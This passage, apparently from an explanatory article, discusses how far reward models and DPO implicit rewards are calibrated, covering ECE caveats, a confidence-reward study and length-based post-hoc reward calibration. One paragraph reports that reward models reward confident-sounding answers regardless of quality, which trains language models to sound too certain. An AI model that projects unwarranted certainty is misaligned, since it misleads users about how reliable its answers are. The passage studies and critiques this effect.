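An ECE below 0.1 is encouraging but not strong evidence of calibration. A model that gives every pair 50% has an ECE of 0 when each pair counts in both orders, and the smaller models' probabilities were concentrated around 50%. The researchers had also rejected settings with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. For the implicit reward model, they always selected a β of 0.01, the lowest value they tried. At that value, a preference probability of 70% requires a log-ratio gap of 85 nats.

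RewardBench also has only one fixed label per pair, so the result doesn't show that a 70% implicit preference matches 70% of human votes, either for a single pair or on average. *TUR-DPO* (2026) also reports ECE for DPO-trained models, but computes it from the confidence of separate verifiers and judges, not from preference probabilities.

### Two corrections called reward calibration

Fitting a multiplier to held-out votes would correct preference probabilities that are too extreme or too cautious. Two other corrections called "reward calibration" have different aims.

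*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favour responses that express high confidence, regardless of quality, which teaches language models to sound too certain. The paper tested two remedies. One adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data, and the other adjusts each reward during reinforcement learning based on its difference from a running average of past rewards. Both reduced the calibration error of the language model's stated confidence while keeping performance close to that of standard PPO. This error compares stated confidence with whether answers are correct, so the improvement doesn't show that reward gaps predict how often people prefer a response.

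*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) corrects reward models that favour long responses by subtracting from each reward the estimated average for responses of that length. For example, if a long response has a reward of 3.0 and a short one 2.4, and the averages for their lengths are 2.5 and 1.5, the corrected rewards are 0.5 and 0.9. The predicted probability that people prefer the long response then falls from 65% to 40%.

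The averages come from a smooth curve fitted to responses that already have rewards, so the method needs no new labels or training. It can process 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. It raised the average RewardBench score of 33 explicit reward models by 3.11 points. Huang and colleagues also applied it to implicit rewards from DPO.

That score counts only correct orderings, so the gain doesn't show better-calibrated probabilities. The method also assumes that longer responses are no better on average. If people prefer longer responses, removing the effect of length could make the rewards worse at predicting how people vote, even if it makes them better at measuring quality.
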